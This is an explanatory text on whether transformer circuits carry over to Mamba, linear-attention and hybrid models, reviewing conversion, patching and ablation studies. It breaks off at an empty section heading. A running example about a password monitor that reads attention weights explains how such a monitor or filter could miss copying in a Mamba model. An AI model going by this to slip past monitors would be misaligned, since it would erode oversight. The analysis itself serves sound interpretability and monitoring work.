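Training a large recurrent model from scratch is expensive, so many groups start from a trained transformer. They replace some or all of its attention layers with linear attention or another recurrent layer, keep most of the other weights, and train this student model to imitate the original. This seems a more promising route for the second step, because the student doesn't have to learn the mechanism without a teacher.

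How much it inherits depends on what it has to match. Let $a_{ts}$ be the teacher's attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, $y_t$ the output of one of its layers, and $p_t(w)$ the probability it gives to the next token $w$. With hats for the student's versions, three common training targets are

$$-\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\log\hat a_{ts},\qquad \|y_t-\hat y_t\|^2,\qquad \sum_w p_t(w)\log\frac{p_t(w)}{\hat p_t(w)}.$$

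Matching the attention weights is the strictest requirement. If the weights and values are the same, the attention outputs are the same, and if every layer's outputs agree, so do the predictions. The reverse isn't true. In the three-node graph example, two different sets of attention weights gave the same output of 5, so a student trained only to match outputs could learn either set.

In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) examined what students trained this way actually use. They focused on LoLCATs, a leading conversion method that gives each attention layer two paths. One applies softmax attention to a sliding window of recent tokens (64 in their version), and the other applies linear attention to all earlier tokens. Training first adjusts the linear path until the two paths' combined output matches the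 original layer's, then fine-tunes the model on text.

They converted two models themselves and also tested a Llama-3.1-8B that the LoLCATs developers had converted and published. They then switched off one path at a time and measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Active paths | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (published conversion) |
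|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window alone | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear attention alone | 34.8 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| No attention | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

The converted Mistral recovered 96% of the original's accuracy but hardly used the linear attention that had replaced most of its softmax attention. Removing the linear path changed nothing, and the path alone performed about as well as no attention at all. The linear path therefore had not taken over the work of the old attention heads, even though training had matched internal activations layer by layer.

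The cause seems to be the training target, which constrains only the sum of the two paths. The window can bring that sum close to the target with little help from the linear path. Benfeghoul and colleagues tested this by training Mistral's linear path with different targets and then running it alone, before any fine-tuning. Accuracy was 46.9% when training matched the attention weights, 47.2% when it matched the linear path's own output to the original, and 35.4% when it matched the combined output, barely more than with no attention.

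Direct supervision did not guarantee success either. On the two Llama models, the linear path alone scored close to chance with almost every target. The best result, 38.2%, came from matching the linear path's output in Llama-3-8B.

### Making the model use the linear path

Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest trains the linear path alone to match the attention weights and adds the window only when the model is in use. A second, HedgeCATs, starts in the same way but then fine-tunes briefly with both paths active. The third, scheduled dropout, switches the window off at random during fine-tuning, at first 90% of the time and later 50%, so that the model can't rely on it. For Mistral, the results were:

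| Training | Both paths | Window alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.5 | 65.6 | −0.1 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.0 | 61.7 | 4.4 |
| HedgeCATs, one epoch | 65.9 | 65.1 | 0.8 |
| HedgeCATs, five epochs | 65.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |
| Scheduled dropout, one epoch | 66.2 | 62.4 | 3.8 |
| Scheduled dropout, five epochs | 66.3 | 64.0 | 2.3 |

An epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores. All three remedies make the linear path contribute something, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. But its contribution shrinks as fine-tuning continues, even with dropout, and Llama-3-8B shows the same trend. Fine-tuning rewards good predictions regardless of which path produces them, so an internal match that held at the start can fade.

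When the researchers added the window afterwards, nearly all of the linear path's benefit in Mistral came from two of the six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, accuracy rose from 51.2% with the window alone to 70.6% with both paths. On WinoGrande, which consists of short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun or gap, the two scores were identical, probably because the sentences fit inside the window and the linear path had nothing to process. A test with such short inputs can't show whether the path emulates attention, even if the model scores well.

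Even a large difference shows only that the model needs the linear path, which might not attend to the same tokens as the original head. Checking that would require comparing the attention weights after fine-tuning or cutting particular links in both models.

### What more recent conversions measure

Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, start from an emulating construction and then let training move away from it. They convert Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, they replace softmax attention with linear attention and train its feature map until each layer's output resembles the original's. In the second, they copy the linear attention into a Mamba layer, using the keys as $B$ and the queries as $C$. They initialize the decay, convolution and gate to have no effect, so the new layer starts out equivalent to linear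 attention. They then train the model on ordinary text, with no target for its internal activations, and leave the decay, convolution and gate free to change.

The resulting model predicts text almost as well as the original transformer. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 14.01, against 13.86 for the transformer. Both stages help, since the first alone gives 25.7 and the second alone 15.7. The best split of a 10-billion-token budget put 90% into the second stage, where nothing requires the model to keep the construction. When Moudgil and colleagues trained a standard Mamba directly on the transformer's outputs, perplexity stayed above 100, so the starting point matters.

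Moudgil and colleagues judge the student by perplexity and benchmark scores, which can't establish whether it still does what the construction did. One score suggests that the mechanisms differ where recall is important. Accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 42.1% to 32.7%. In about 80% of those passages the word appears earlier, so a model that can look it up has an advantage.

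The models converted in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) have no such gap in retrieval. The method keeps nine of a transformer's 36 attention layers and replaces the other 27 with recurrent layers that edit their state, much like Kimi Delta Attention. Training first matches each new layer's activations to those of the layer it replaces, then matches the model's predictions to the original's on fixed texts. In the last stage, the converted model generates its own text and learns to match the probabilities the original gives at each step. The converted Qwen3-4B found facts hidden in texts of up to 32,000 tokens as reliably as the original, but averaged 67.6% in mathematics, against the original's 81.1%.

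That last stage is also evidence that output matching leaves some of a student's behavior undetermined. A student can agree closely with its teacher on given text and still go wrong when it has to continue from its own mistakes. After 400 million tokens of this stage, the student solved 33.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Students trained on the same number of tokens of fixed text solved about 17%, even when the original model had written the text.

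These scores are also for whole models, so they don't show which layers do the retrieving. The nine remaining attention layers can attend to every earlier token, so the retrieval circuit might lie entirely in them. Raje and colleagues also tried replacing the other 27 layers with sliding windows of 256 tokens instead of recurrent layers. Retrieval at 32,000 tokens fell to about zero, so the nine layers weren't sufficient in that version of the model. But that version didn't receive the long training that the recurrent one did, and with that training the nine layers might have learned to retrieve without the others. Switching off the recurrent layers in the finished model, as Benfeghoul and colleagues did with the linear path, would be a more direct test.

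One paper, *Attention Bridge* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), does measure internal agreement. The researchers train Mamba students from random weights. Small auxiliary networks translate the student's $B$ and $C$ into the transformer's keys and queries, and the loss penalises any mismatch. After training, the researchers discard the translators. In a small vision Mamba, the hidden attention matrices became much more similar to a transformer's after the third layer. Since the loss pushes towards something very close to that similarity, this mostly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show that the student uses the matched attention as the transformer does.

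Two other results from Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest caution. With a tenth of the usual training images, matching internal layers as well as outputs raised the student's accuracy from 42.0% to 49.2%. Pairing the student's layers with random layers of the transformer raised it almost as much, to 48.7%, so most of the benefit did not depend on each layer learning the function of its counterpart. With the full set of images, the student reached 74.6% without internal matching, 74.9% when internal matching stopped after 50 epochs, and 71.3% when it continued for all 300. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that prolonged matching may keep the student from developing representations that suit its own architecture. If so, a company that optimises for accuracy will tend to stop matching early, and the finished model may have moved away from the transformer's mechanism.

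### Retraining a transformer as a diffusion model

None of these conversion studies compares circuits before and after, but a study of another kind of conversion does. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts from a text with many tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, using the context on both sides. An autoregressive transformer can be retrained into such a model. This changes what the network learns to do and which positions it can attend to, but keeps the same layers and heads, so circuits should carry over more easily than in a switch to a recurrent architecture.

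Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. For each task, they chose 500 examples that both models in a pair solved, estimated how much each internal connection affected the answer, and kept the 1,000 most important connections in each model. They measured overlap as the number of connections kept in both models divided by the number kept in at least one, and depth as the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

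| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Depth, Qwen pair | Overlap, LLaMA pair | Depth, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, so early choices depend on the end result. The two models shared only about 16 of their 1,000 most important connections (an overlap of 0.008), and the important components moved from the middle of the network to its first layers. For indirect object identification, which a model can solve by reading from left to right, the Qwen pair shared about 320. The models had kept connections that mattered for this task, since removing the shared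 ones reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of others left it at 92.4%.

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves a mechanism where it still suits the task and reorganises it where the task depends on the whole text. The depths fit that conclusion better than the overlaps do. Gap-filling depends on context from both sides, yet in the Qwen pair it has a higher overlap than indirect object identification. The study also lacks a control in which the original model received the same amount of further training without the change to diffusion, so some of the difference may come from new data. Overlap measures whether the same parts play the same roles, so a model that ran the old algorithm in earlier layers would also have a low overlap.

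Still, both models in each pair answered the studied examples correctly, and the newer model was trained starting from the older model's weights. For Countdown, that was not enough to preserve the important connections. Researchers therefore have to check separately for each behaviour whether a circuit survives retraining, even when the architecture barely changes.

### When matching internals makes transfer more credible

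Suppose the company with the password monitor converts its own transformer instead of switching to an unrelated recurrent model. Its engineers know which induction head copies the passwords, so they can train its replacement to reproduce that head's attention weights. This is a better reason to expect the same mechanism than equal test scores, provided that the replacement has to match the weights on its own. If the layer also has a sliding window and training only matches the combined output of the window and the replacement, the replacement may learn nothing, as in the LoLCATs models.

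The target should also be as detailed as the explanation it is meant to preserve. The monitor relies on where the head attends. A match between layer outputs could preserve the copying but spread the attention differently, so the alarm would miss passwords. If the engineers only needed to know that the layer delivers the password to the final position, matching its output would matter more than matching its weights.

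The engineers have to measure any match again on the model they release, because most of the methods above drop the internal target before the last stage of training, which often produces most of the improvement. They could keep the target for the one head they care about and accept some loss of accuracy. Otherwise they should treat the match as a starting condition that later training may have undone.

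Finally, the engineers need to cut the replacement's link to the password and check whether the copying stops, using documents long enough that no window or remaining attention layer can copy the password instead. If the copying continues, the model has another route that the monitor doesn't cover. If it stops, they have evidence from the converted model itself that the replacement does the copying, and the conversion has mainly helped them decide where to look.

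## Induction and name-copying in transformers and in Mamba

Researchers have compared transformers and recurrent models most closely on two copying tasks, associative recall and completing a sentence with the right name. They intervened on both architectures, so these experiments are the best available test of the third step of the four-step argument, that one network has the mechanism found in the other.

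When a transformer uses induction to copy B after a second A, the vector at B's position records that A came before B. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this record as the identity of A, stored in its own subspace. Induction heads also form in networks trained on ordinary text. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) found signs of one previous-token head and two induction heads among the 16 heads of a small transformer trained on web pages. If another network has the same circuit, it should store the link between A and B at B's position, and an intervention there should control the answer.

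### Where small networks keep the link

Arora and colleagues ran this test on seven architectures. Each network had two layers and was trained on about 100,000 sequences of 32 key-value pairs. They corrupted the key and restored one position at a time, as in the transformer experiment described earlier.

Besides attention and Mamba, the set included DeltaNet and Hyena, which mixes tokens through long convolutions. Based alternates layers that contain a short convolution with layers of linear attention. For networks with vectors of 256 numbers, the probability of the correct answer was, in per cent:

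| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, hardly learned the task at any size.

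In attention and Based, restoring the value's position recovers the answer completely, as induction requires. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, it recovers almost none of it, while restoring the query's position recovers it completely. These networks therefore use direct retrieval in the first layer. One layer should then be enough, and a one-layer Mamba did answer 96.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. Attention and Based failed with a single layer.

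The architecture didn't completely determine which layer did the lookup. In one Mamba model with 32-dimensional vectors, restoring the key's position gave 70.9% out of a possible 74.4%, so the second layer must have done it.

### Two steps inside one layer

Based also stores its past in a fixed-size state, so recurrence alone can't explain why Mamba differs from attention here. The important difference seems to be where the short convolution sits. Based puts the convolution and the linear attention in separate layers, while every Mamba layer has a convolution followed by a state update.

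Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions than the default, which covers the current token and the three before it. Mamba still learned recall when the convolution covered two or three tokens, but its performance was close to zero when the convolution covered only the current token or was removed. Two tokens is the shortest span that lets the layer combine a value with the key before it. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. A short convolution isn't sufficient, though, since Hyena has one and still fails to learn recall.

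They then corrupted the key, restored the output of the convolution inside a Mamba layer at one position, and checked whether the answer came back. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had noticeably learned the task, the first layer's convolution had carried the information about the key to the position of the next key. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 C, the link between C and 3 therefore enters the state at the F. In the tenth network, the link entered the state at the value, as it would in a transformer, but in the second layer.

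Mamba associates the key with the value before it retrieves anything. An intervention between layers can't detect this, because both steps finish before the layer produces its output. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, if induction means any process that first associates and then retrieves. They acknowledge that moving both the key and the value to the following key is unusual.

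### The state as a lookup table

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how one such layer can solve recall. They stripped Mamba of its gate, decay and nonlinearities, which leaves linear attention with a convolution in front of it. Their convolution covers two tokens, so at position $t$ the layer receives the pair $(x_{t-1},x_t)$. It uses the earlier token as the key when it writes to the state and the current token as the query when it reads. The output is

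$$y_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}x_\tau\,\langle x_{\tau-1},x_t\rangle .$$

If every token has its own coordinate, the product in angle brackets is 1 when the token before position $\tau$ matches the queried token, and 0 otherwise. For the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 C, the state records that 2 followed A, C followed 2, 3 followed C, and so on. A query of C therefore returns 3. Half of the stored pairs, such as "C followed 2", are useless for the task, but no query retrieves them.

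A separate coordinate for every token would require an enormous state. The network can instead give the tokens vectors that are nearly perpendicular, and then the state resembles a hash table, a compact store in which different entries can interfere slightly. For a state of $N$ numbers per channel, token vectors of length $D$, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $F$ stored facts, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

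$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $N=16$, $D=64$ and $V=1{,}024$, this gives about 97% for 16 facts, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64. Each additional fact adds noise to every lookup.

To find out whether training produces this circuit, Koren and colleagues compared products of weight matrices that stay the same when the network's internal coordinates are rotated. Such rotations can change the individual weights without changing what the network computes, so the weights can't be compared directly. In a trained version of the simplified layer, these products had almost exactly the expected structure, in which queries match only the token before each stored value and the output uses only the value itself. The state looked random, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary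 showed the table of pairs. The simplified layer failed completely without its convolution.

The evidence for the complete Mamba layer is weaker. Its accuracy follows a curve of the same shape only after one constant is adjusted, and Koren and colleagues describe this as an empirical match, not a proof of equivalence.

Their circuit stores each key-value pair at the value's position, while nine of the ten networks above stored it at the next key. Both are possible because the convolutions differ in width. A two-token convolution at the next key covers only that key and the value before it, so a single layer with such a convolution has to associate the original key with its value at the value's position. Mamba's default convolution reaches further back and can make the association one position later. Recurrence therefore doesn't require this delay, which the wider convolution makes possible.

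### Whether Mamba needs its convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto's *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the ablations. On a version of the task with several queries per sequence, their one-layer Mamba reached 99% accuracy, and 98% without the convolution. They attribute many earlier failures to training. Transformers learned recall over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training update), whereas Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range that a coarse search can miss. The shape of the network also mattered on a copying task. A Mamba with 24 layers and 150 million parameters reached 16%, while a wider one with 12 layers and the same number of parameters reached 100%.

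Boesch and Wee investigated the disagreement using small recurrent layers with equal amounts of memory. In a DeltaNet-style layer with decay, adding a convolution raised recall from 0.518 to 0.983 when both versions used the same learning rate. When each version used its best learning rate, recall was 0.870 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, so much of the apparent need for a convolution had been a training problem. Their Mamba-2 layer did seem to need one. Across the three learning rates they tried, its recall never exceeded 0.172 without a convolution, compared with 0.592 with one. But this layer was their own implementation and trained less well than the official Mamba-2, which reached 0.955 after tuning, so the result doesn't settle whether Mamba itself needs a convolution.

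These retraining experiments test whether a network can learn recall without a convolution, while the interventions show what networks with a convolution use it for, so the two don't contradict each other. If Okpekpe and Orvieto are right, a Mamba trained without a convolution must pair keys with values by some other means, which they don't identify. One possibility is the decay, because each token in Mamba determines how much of the earlier state survives, and a value could therefore alter what the state already holds about the key. This would be a third mechanism for the same task, and only interventions could reveal it.

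They also ran the converse experiment, adding a convolution to attention. A one-layer attention network reached 2% without a convolution and 99% with one before the queries, keys and values. Adding the convolution to the keys alone, or to the values alone, worked equally well. This fits the comparison between Based and Mamba. Once a network has a part that joins neighbouring tokens, a single layer can complete the task, whether that layer uses softmax attention or a recurrence. A network's components and their order may predict its circuit better than its architecture family does.

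### When the key and value are not neighbours

In ordinary recall sequences, every value directly follows its key, which is ideal for a short convolution. In natural language, other words can come between the two. For example, to complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to link *John* with *chicken*. Arora and colleagues built a synthetic task with such gaps, called Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates tree-structured strings, and the model has to identify a token's parent, which may be several tokens away.

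Most architectures kept the pattern they had shown on simple recall. Restoring the value worked for attention and Based, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieved within one layer. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size, even though the varying distances should have been hard for its convolution.

Removing the convolution changed the result. Mamba still learned the task, reaching 93.4% with vectors of 256 numbers, slightly more than Based at 92.2%. But restoring the value now recovered most of the performance, so Mamba had learned the transformer's two-layer arrangement, in which the first layer stores the association at the value and the second layer looks it up.

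This is some of the best evidence for universality at the level of the algorithm, since two very different layers split the task in the same way. It also shows that the arrangement can easily change, since adding one part to the same architecture makes it do the task differently. Neither arrangement seems to generalise better. When the researchers held out a fifth of the possible question-answer pairs from training, all the architectures did worse on those pairs (attention fell from 95.6% to 68.1%), and direct retrieval had no consistent disadvantage.

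### Induction in a pretrained Mamba

Language models learn from far more varied text than these small networks do, and nobody designs their training around recall. Wang and colleagues therefore compared two pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba with 130 million parameters. Both were trained on the same text collection and use the same tokenizer.

They first compared the models' features, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, here 24,576 per layer. For each feature in Pythia, they searched Mamba for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and another Pythia trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between separately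 trained autoencoders on the same Pythia. The difference in architecture therefore accounts for only a small part of the mismatch. Matching features also tended to appear at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its counterpart around Mamba's twelfth.

The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, though some of those pairs still seemed to share a theme. A high average correlation can therefore largely reflect the vocabulary that both models have to represent. It also doesn't measure how each model computes or uses its features, so the circuits have to be tested separately.

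Wang and colleagues used path patching to test each of Mamba's 24 layers on random sequences in which A is followed by B and later appears again. They replaced B with another token in a corrupted run, then copied the state just before the second A from that run into the intact one, one layer at a time. They measured the change in the logit of B, the score that the model converts into a probability. Most layers had little effect. Patching layer 17 (counting from 0) lowered the logit by 8 to 10, depending on the distance between the two A's. The next most consistent effect, at layer 20, was a drop of at most 2. A drop of 9 reduces the probability of B, relative to that of a token whose logit doesn't change, by a factor of about 8,000.

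Next they looked for where B enters that state. Overwriting the input to the state at B's own position changed the logit by at most 0.01, while doing so one position later lowered it by 9 to 17. Finally, they overwrote the input to the convolution instead. Changing it at the position of either A or B lowered the logit by 8 to 15. So the convolution in layer 17 gathers A and B and writes both into the state one token later. The nine small networks had the same delay, since the token after a value in their sequences is the next key.

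The layer that stores the pair also retrieves it, as in the small networks. In the pretrained model, this layer is about 70% of the way through the network. Earlier layers have already processed the tokens by then, so the link may involve more than the tokens' identities. Wang and colleagues used random sequences, which leaves open whether the same layer handles copying in normal prose.

### Copying the right name

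Indirect object identification requires a model to complete a sentence with the one name that hasn't been repeated, which takes more than finding a repeated token. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used sentences with three names, like "Ann, Bob and Carl went to the shop. Carl and Ann gave a book to", where the answer is Bob. They chose a Mamba with 370 million parameters and 48 layers because it was the smallest that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy.

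Several experiments singled out layer 39. Replacing its input with activations from a sentence with different names disrupted the answer, as did removing its output. Another experiment blocked all layers from passing the relevant information between tokens, then restored them one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first to help. Every set of layers that could do the task included layers 15 and 39.

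They then tested the convolution in layer 39 one piece at a time, by overwriting its input from the current token or from either of the two tokens before it. The input that mattered was the one from the previous token, at the position just after a name. In the example, this means Bob enters the state at the word "and". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay for names in their smaller Mamba.

The researchers used this knowledge to control the model's output. For each name, they averaged the activations just after it across many sentences. They then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another, which made the model prefer the intended name more than 95% of the time. Because the method uses fixed vectors instead of training a flexible alignment map, it avoids the risk that the map itself carries out the algorithm.

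A name's average worked in any of the first three name positions but much less well in the last two, where names occur for the second time. The convolution in layer 39 doesn't reach far enough back to detect these repetitions, so earlier layers must have marked them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't find out how the earlier layers do this or how later layers use the result. Because the task depends on knowing which names are repeated, their study explains how names reach the final position better than how the model chooses among them. The explanation is too incomplete to show that Mamba uses the same algorithm as the known GPT-2 circuit.

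None of these studies explains why the information enters the state one position late. The delay probably isn't peculiar to one series of models, because the small networks also learned it, in separate training on a different task. The two pretrained models alone couldn't settle this, since they come from the same public series and could share a quirk from its training. In the 370-million-parameter model, for example, the part of the convolution that should cover the token three positions back is always zero, probably because of a bug.

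### The same algorithm, or a different mechanism

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Each model combines a token with the one before it, stores the result as a key and a value, and retrieves the value when the key appears again. Sharma and colleagues see a similar parallel in factual recall. When their Mamba model recalled a fact about a subject, the activations that mattered were at the subject's last token and in a specific range of layers, as in transformers. They speculate that the task itself produces this pattern, because a model that reads left to right can't identify a subject until its name is complete.

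Arora and colleagues emphasise the differences and argue that networks with similar accuracy can still differ in substance. Later work often cites them for that point. For instance, *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) cites their study as evidence that architectures can solve the same task by "quite different mechanisms".

The experiments agree, so the disagreement is mostly about the level of description. Both architectures plausibly run the same algorithm if it is described as having one intermediate variable, "the token that followed A", whose location doesn't matter. But their circuits don't match part by part, because the transformer spreads over two layers what Mamba does in one, and Mamba has no separate part for each comparison between tokens. Even the looser match is only plausible, because Wang and colleagues compared diagrams of the circuits and acknowledge that they didn't measure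 the similarity. A more rigorous test would fix one algorithm in advance and run the same interchange interventions on both models, choosing the variable's position separately for each.

The looser description also leaves out how the two mechanisms fail. Softmax attention can single out one stored key, whereas the pairs in Mamba's table interfere with each other. Mamba's state also loses some kinds of content more than others. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports substantially greater losses for organisation names, mathematical tokens and non-standard dialects of English when networks were trained to reconstruct text from Mamba's state. Over a long document, "the model returns whatever followed A" could therefore hold for a transformer but fail for a Mamba that passed the same short tests, because the Mamba might return people's names but lose company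 names.

There is even less circuit evidence for newer recurrent layers. The small DeltaNet retrieved within a single layer, but Arora and colleagues intervened on the convolution only in Mamba, so it remains unclear how DeltaNet forms its associations. Success on synthetic recall also may not carry over to real text. *M²RNN* (2026) cites earlier work in which DeltaNet did well on synthetic tasks but retrieved less from real documents than Mamba-2. In the paper's own tests, a DeltaNet with added decay did better than Mamba-2, which the paper attributes to this DeltaNet's state being three times as large.

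### A prediction that fails

Suppose the engineers with the password monitor now run the pretrained Mamba that Wang and colleagues studied on a document in which a one-token password comes just after a username. Based on the transformer circuit, they expect the layer that copies the password to take it in at the password's own position. They therefore overwrite the input to each layer's state at that position and check whether the model still repeats the password.

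If Mamba handles the password like the tokens in the random sequences, the intervention will have almost no effect, since in layer 17 it changed the logit by at most 0.01. The engineers might conclude that this layer plays no part in copying passwords, when it is the layer that matters most. A filter that erased the password at that point would also be ineffective, because the password enters the state with the next token. The corresponding prediction also fails in the small networks. Restoring the value between the layers should have brought the probability of the right answer back to 90.3%, but it stayed at 5.4%.

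They would have done better with the looser explanation, which implies only that the model must combine the username with the password somewhere and keep the result until the username returns. They would then have searched across positions and the components inside each layer, and found the token after the password. The looser explanation also suggests an intervention that doesn't require knowing about the delay. The password is still at its own position before the convolution, and overwriting it there in layer 17 does disrupt the copying.

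The delay would also affect a monitor that reads attention weights. In the hidden attention matrix of Mamba's state update, the large weight would fall on the token after the password. An alarm triggered by weight on the password could therefore fail to go off while the model copied it. A matrix that includes the convolution should assign some of that weight back to the password, but the engineers would have to check this on documents where they know the model copies.

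## Retrieval in hybrid models, and components moved between architectures

When a transformer and a Mamba model do the same task differently, the cause may be the architecture or an accident of training. Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison because both kinds of layer train together on the same text. Both also read the same residual stream, which is a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Researchers can therefore see which kind of layer performs a task that either could do on short texts.

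Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, distinguish sequential hybrids, which alternate recurrent and attention layers, from parallel hybrids, which run both inside every layer. Studies of retrieval from 2025 and 2026 used these models, among others:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma | Gated recurrence with a vector as its state | 2 (attention reaches back 2,048 tokens) |
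| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Zamba2-7B | Mamba-2 | 6 (two attention layers, reused at several depths) |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Mamba | 7 |
| Granite 4.0-H | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 | Both in every layer |

Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with decay, so it is closely related to Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly the same proportion of recurrent layers as Qwen3.5.

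### Gather and aggregate

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) starts from the observation that state space models that match transformers on other knowledge tests often do badly on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A model has to answer with a letter, so it must know the answer and also find the letter next to it in the prompt.

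They removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, one at a time. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, but the MMLU score held up until they removed one particular layer. They then took the shortest version of the model that still did well and silenced all but one attention head in each of its last two layers. It scored 66.3%. Without either of those two heads, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

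The first head, a gather head, summarizes each answer option in the vector at the option's last token, a line break. The second, an aggregate head, attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and gives the most weight to the right one. This mechanism resembles induction, but it stores a whole phrase instead of a single token. The same heads also matter for plain recall. With 20 key-value pairs in the prompt, accuracy fell from 85.6% in the full model to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

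Bick and colleagues found heads with the same two roles in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention, and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama. They cut each model down in the same way and got these MMLU scores, in per cent:

| Model | Both kinds of head | Without gather heads | Without aggregate heads | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
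| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

They also masked the heads' attention matrices so that gather heads could attend only within one answer option and aggregate heads only to the options' last tokens. They report that accuracy did not drop. This result supports the two-stage description better than the ablations do, because it tests what the heads attend to and not just whether the model depends on them.

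Llamba is weak evidence for convergence, since it learned from Llama and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence, but it still scored well above chance with one of the two steps removed. If retrieval relied entirely on the two steps in sequence, removing either should make it fail, as it does in Llama, so some of Falcon-Mamba's retrieval must work another way. Its heads also spread their attention over neighbouring tokens, and it needed four channels for each step where Llama needed one head.

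This account seems to conflict with the finding of Arora and colleagues that small Mamba networks retrieve within a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to shallow networks and synthetic tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because a pretrained Mamba also stored and retrieved a token pair in one layer. The length of the stored item may also matter, because Mamba's convolution is too short to summarise a ten-word answer, so an earlier layer may have to do that.

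In a hybrid, attention performs the aggregate step. Bick and colleagues stopped the final position in Zamba2-7B from attending to anything through nine chosen attention heads. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9% even though every recurrent layer was intact, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and converting the other 492 into recurrent heads. Afterwards, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. However, the developers built this division into the hybrid, whereas Zamba2's emerged during training.

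### Removing one kind of layer

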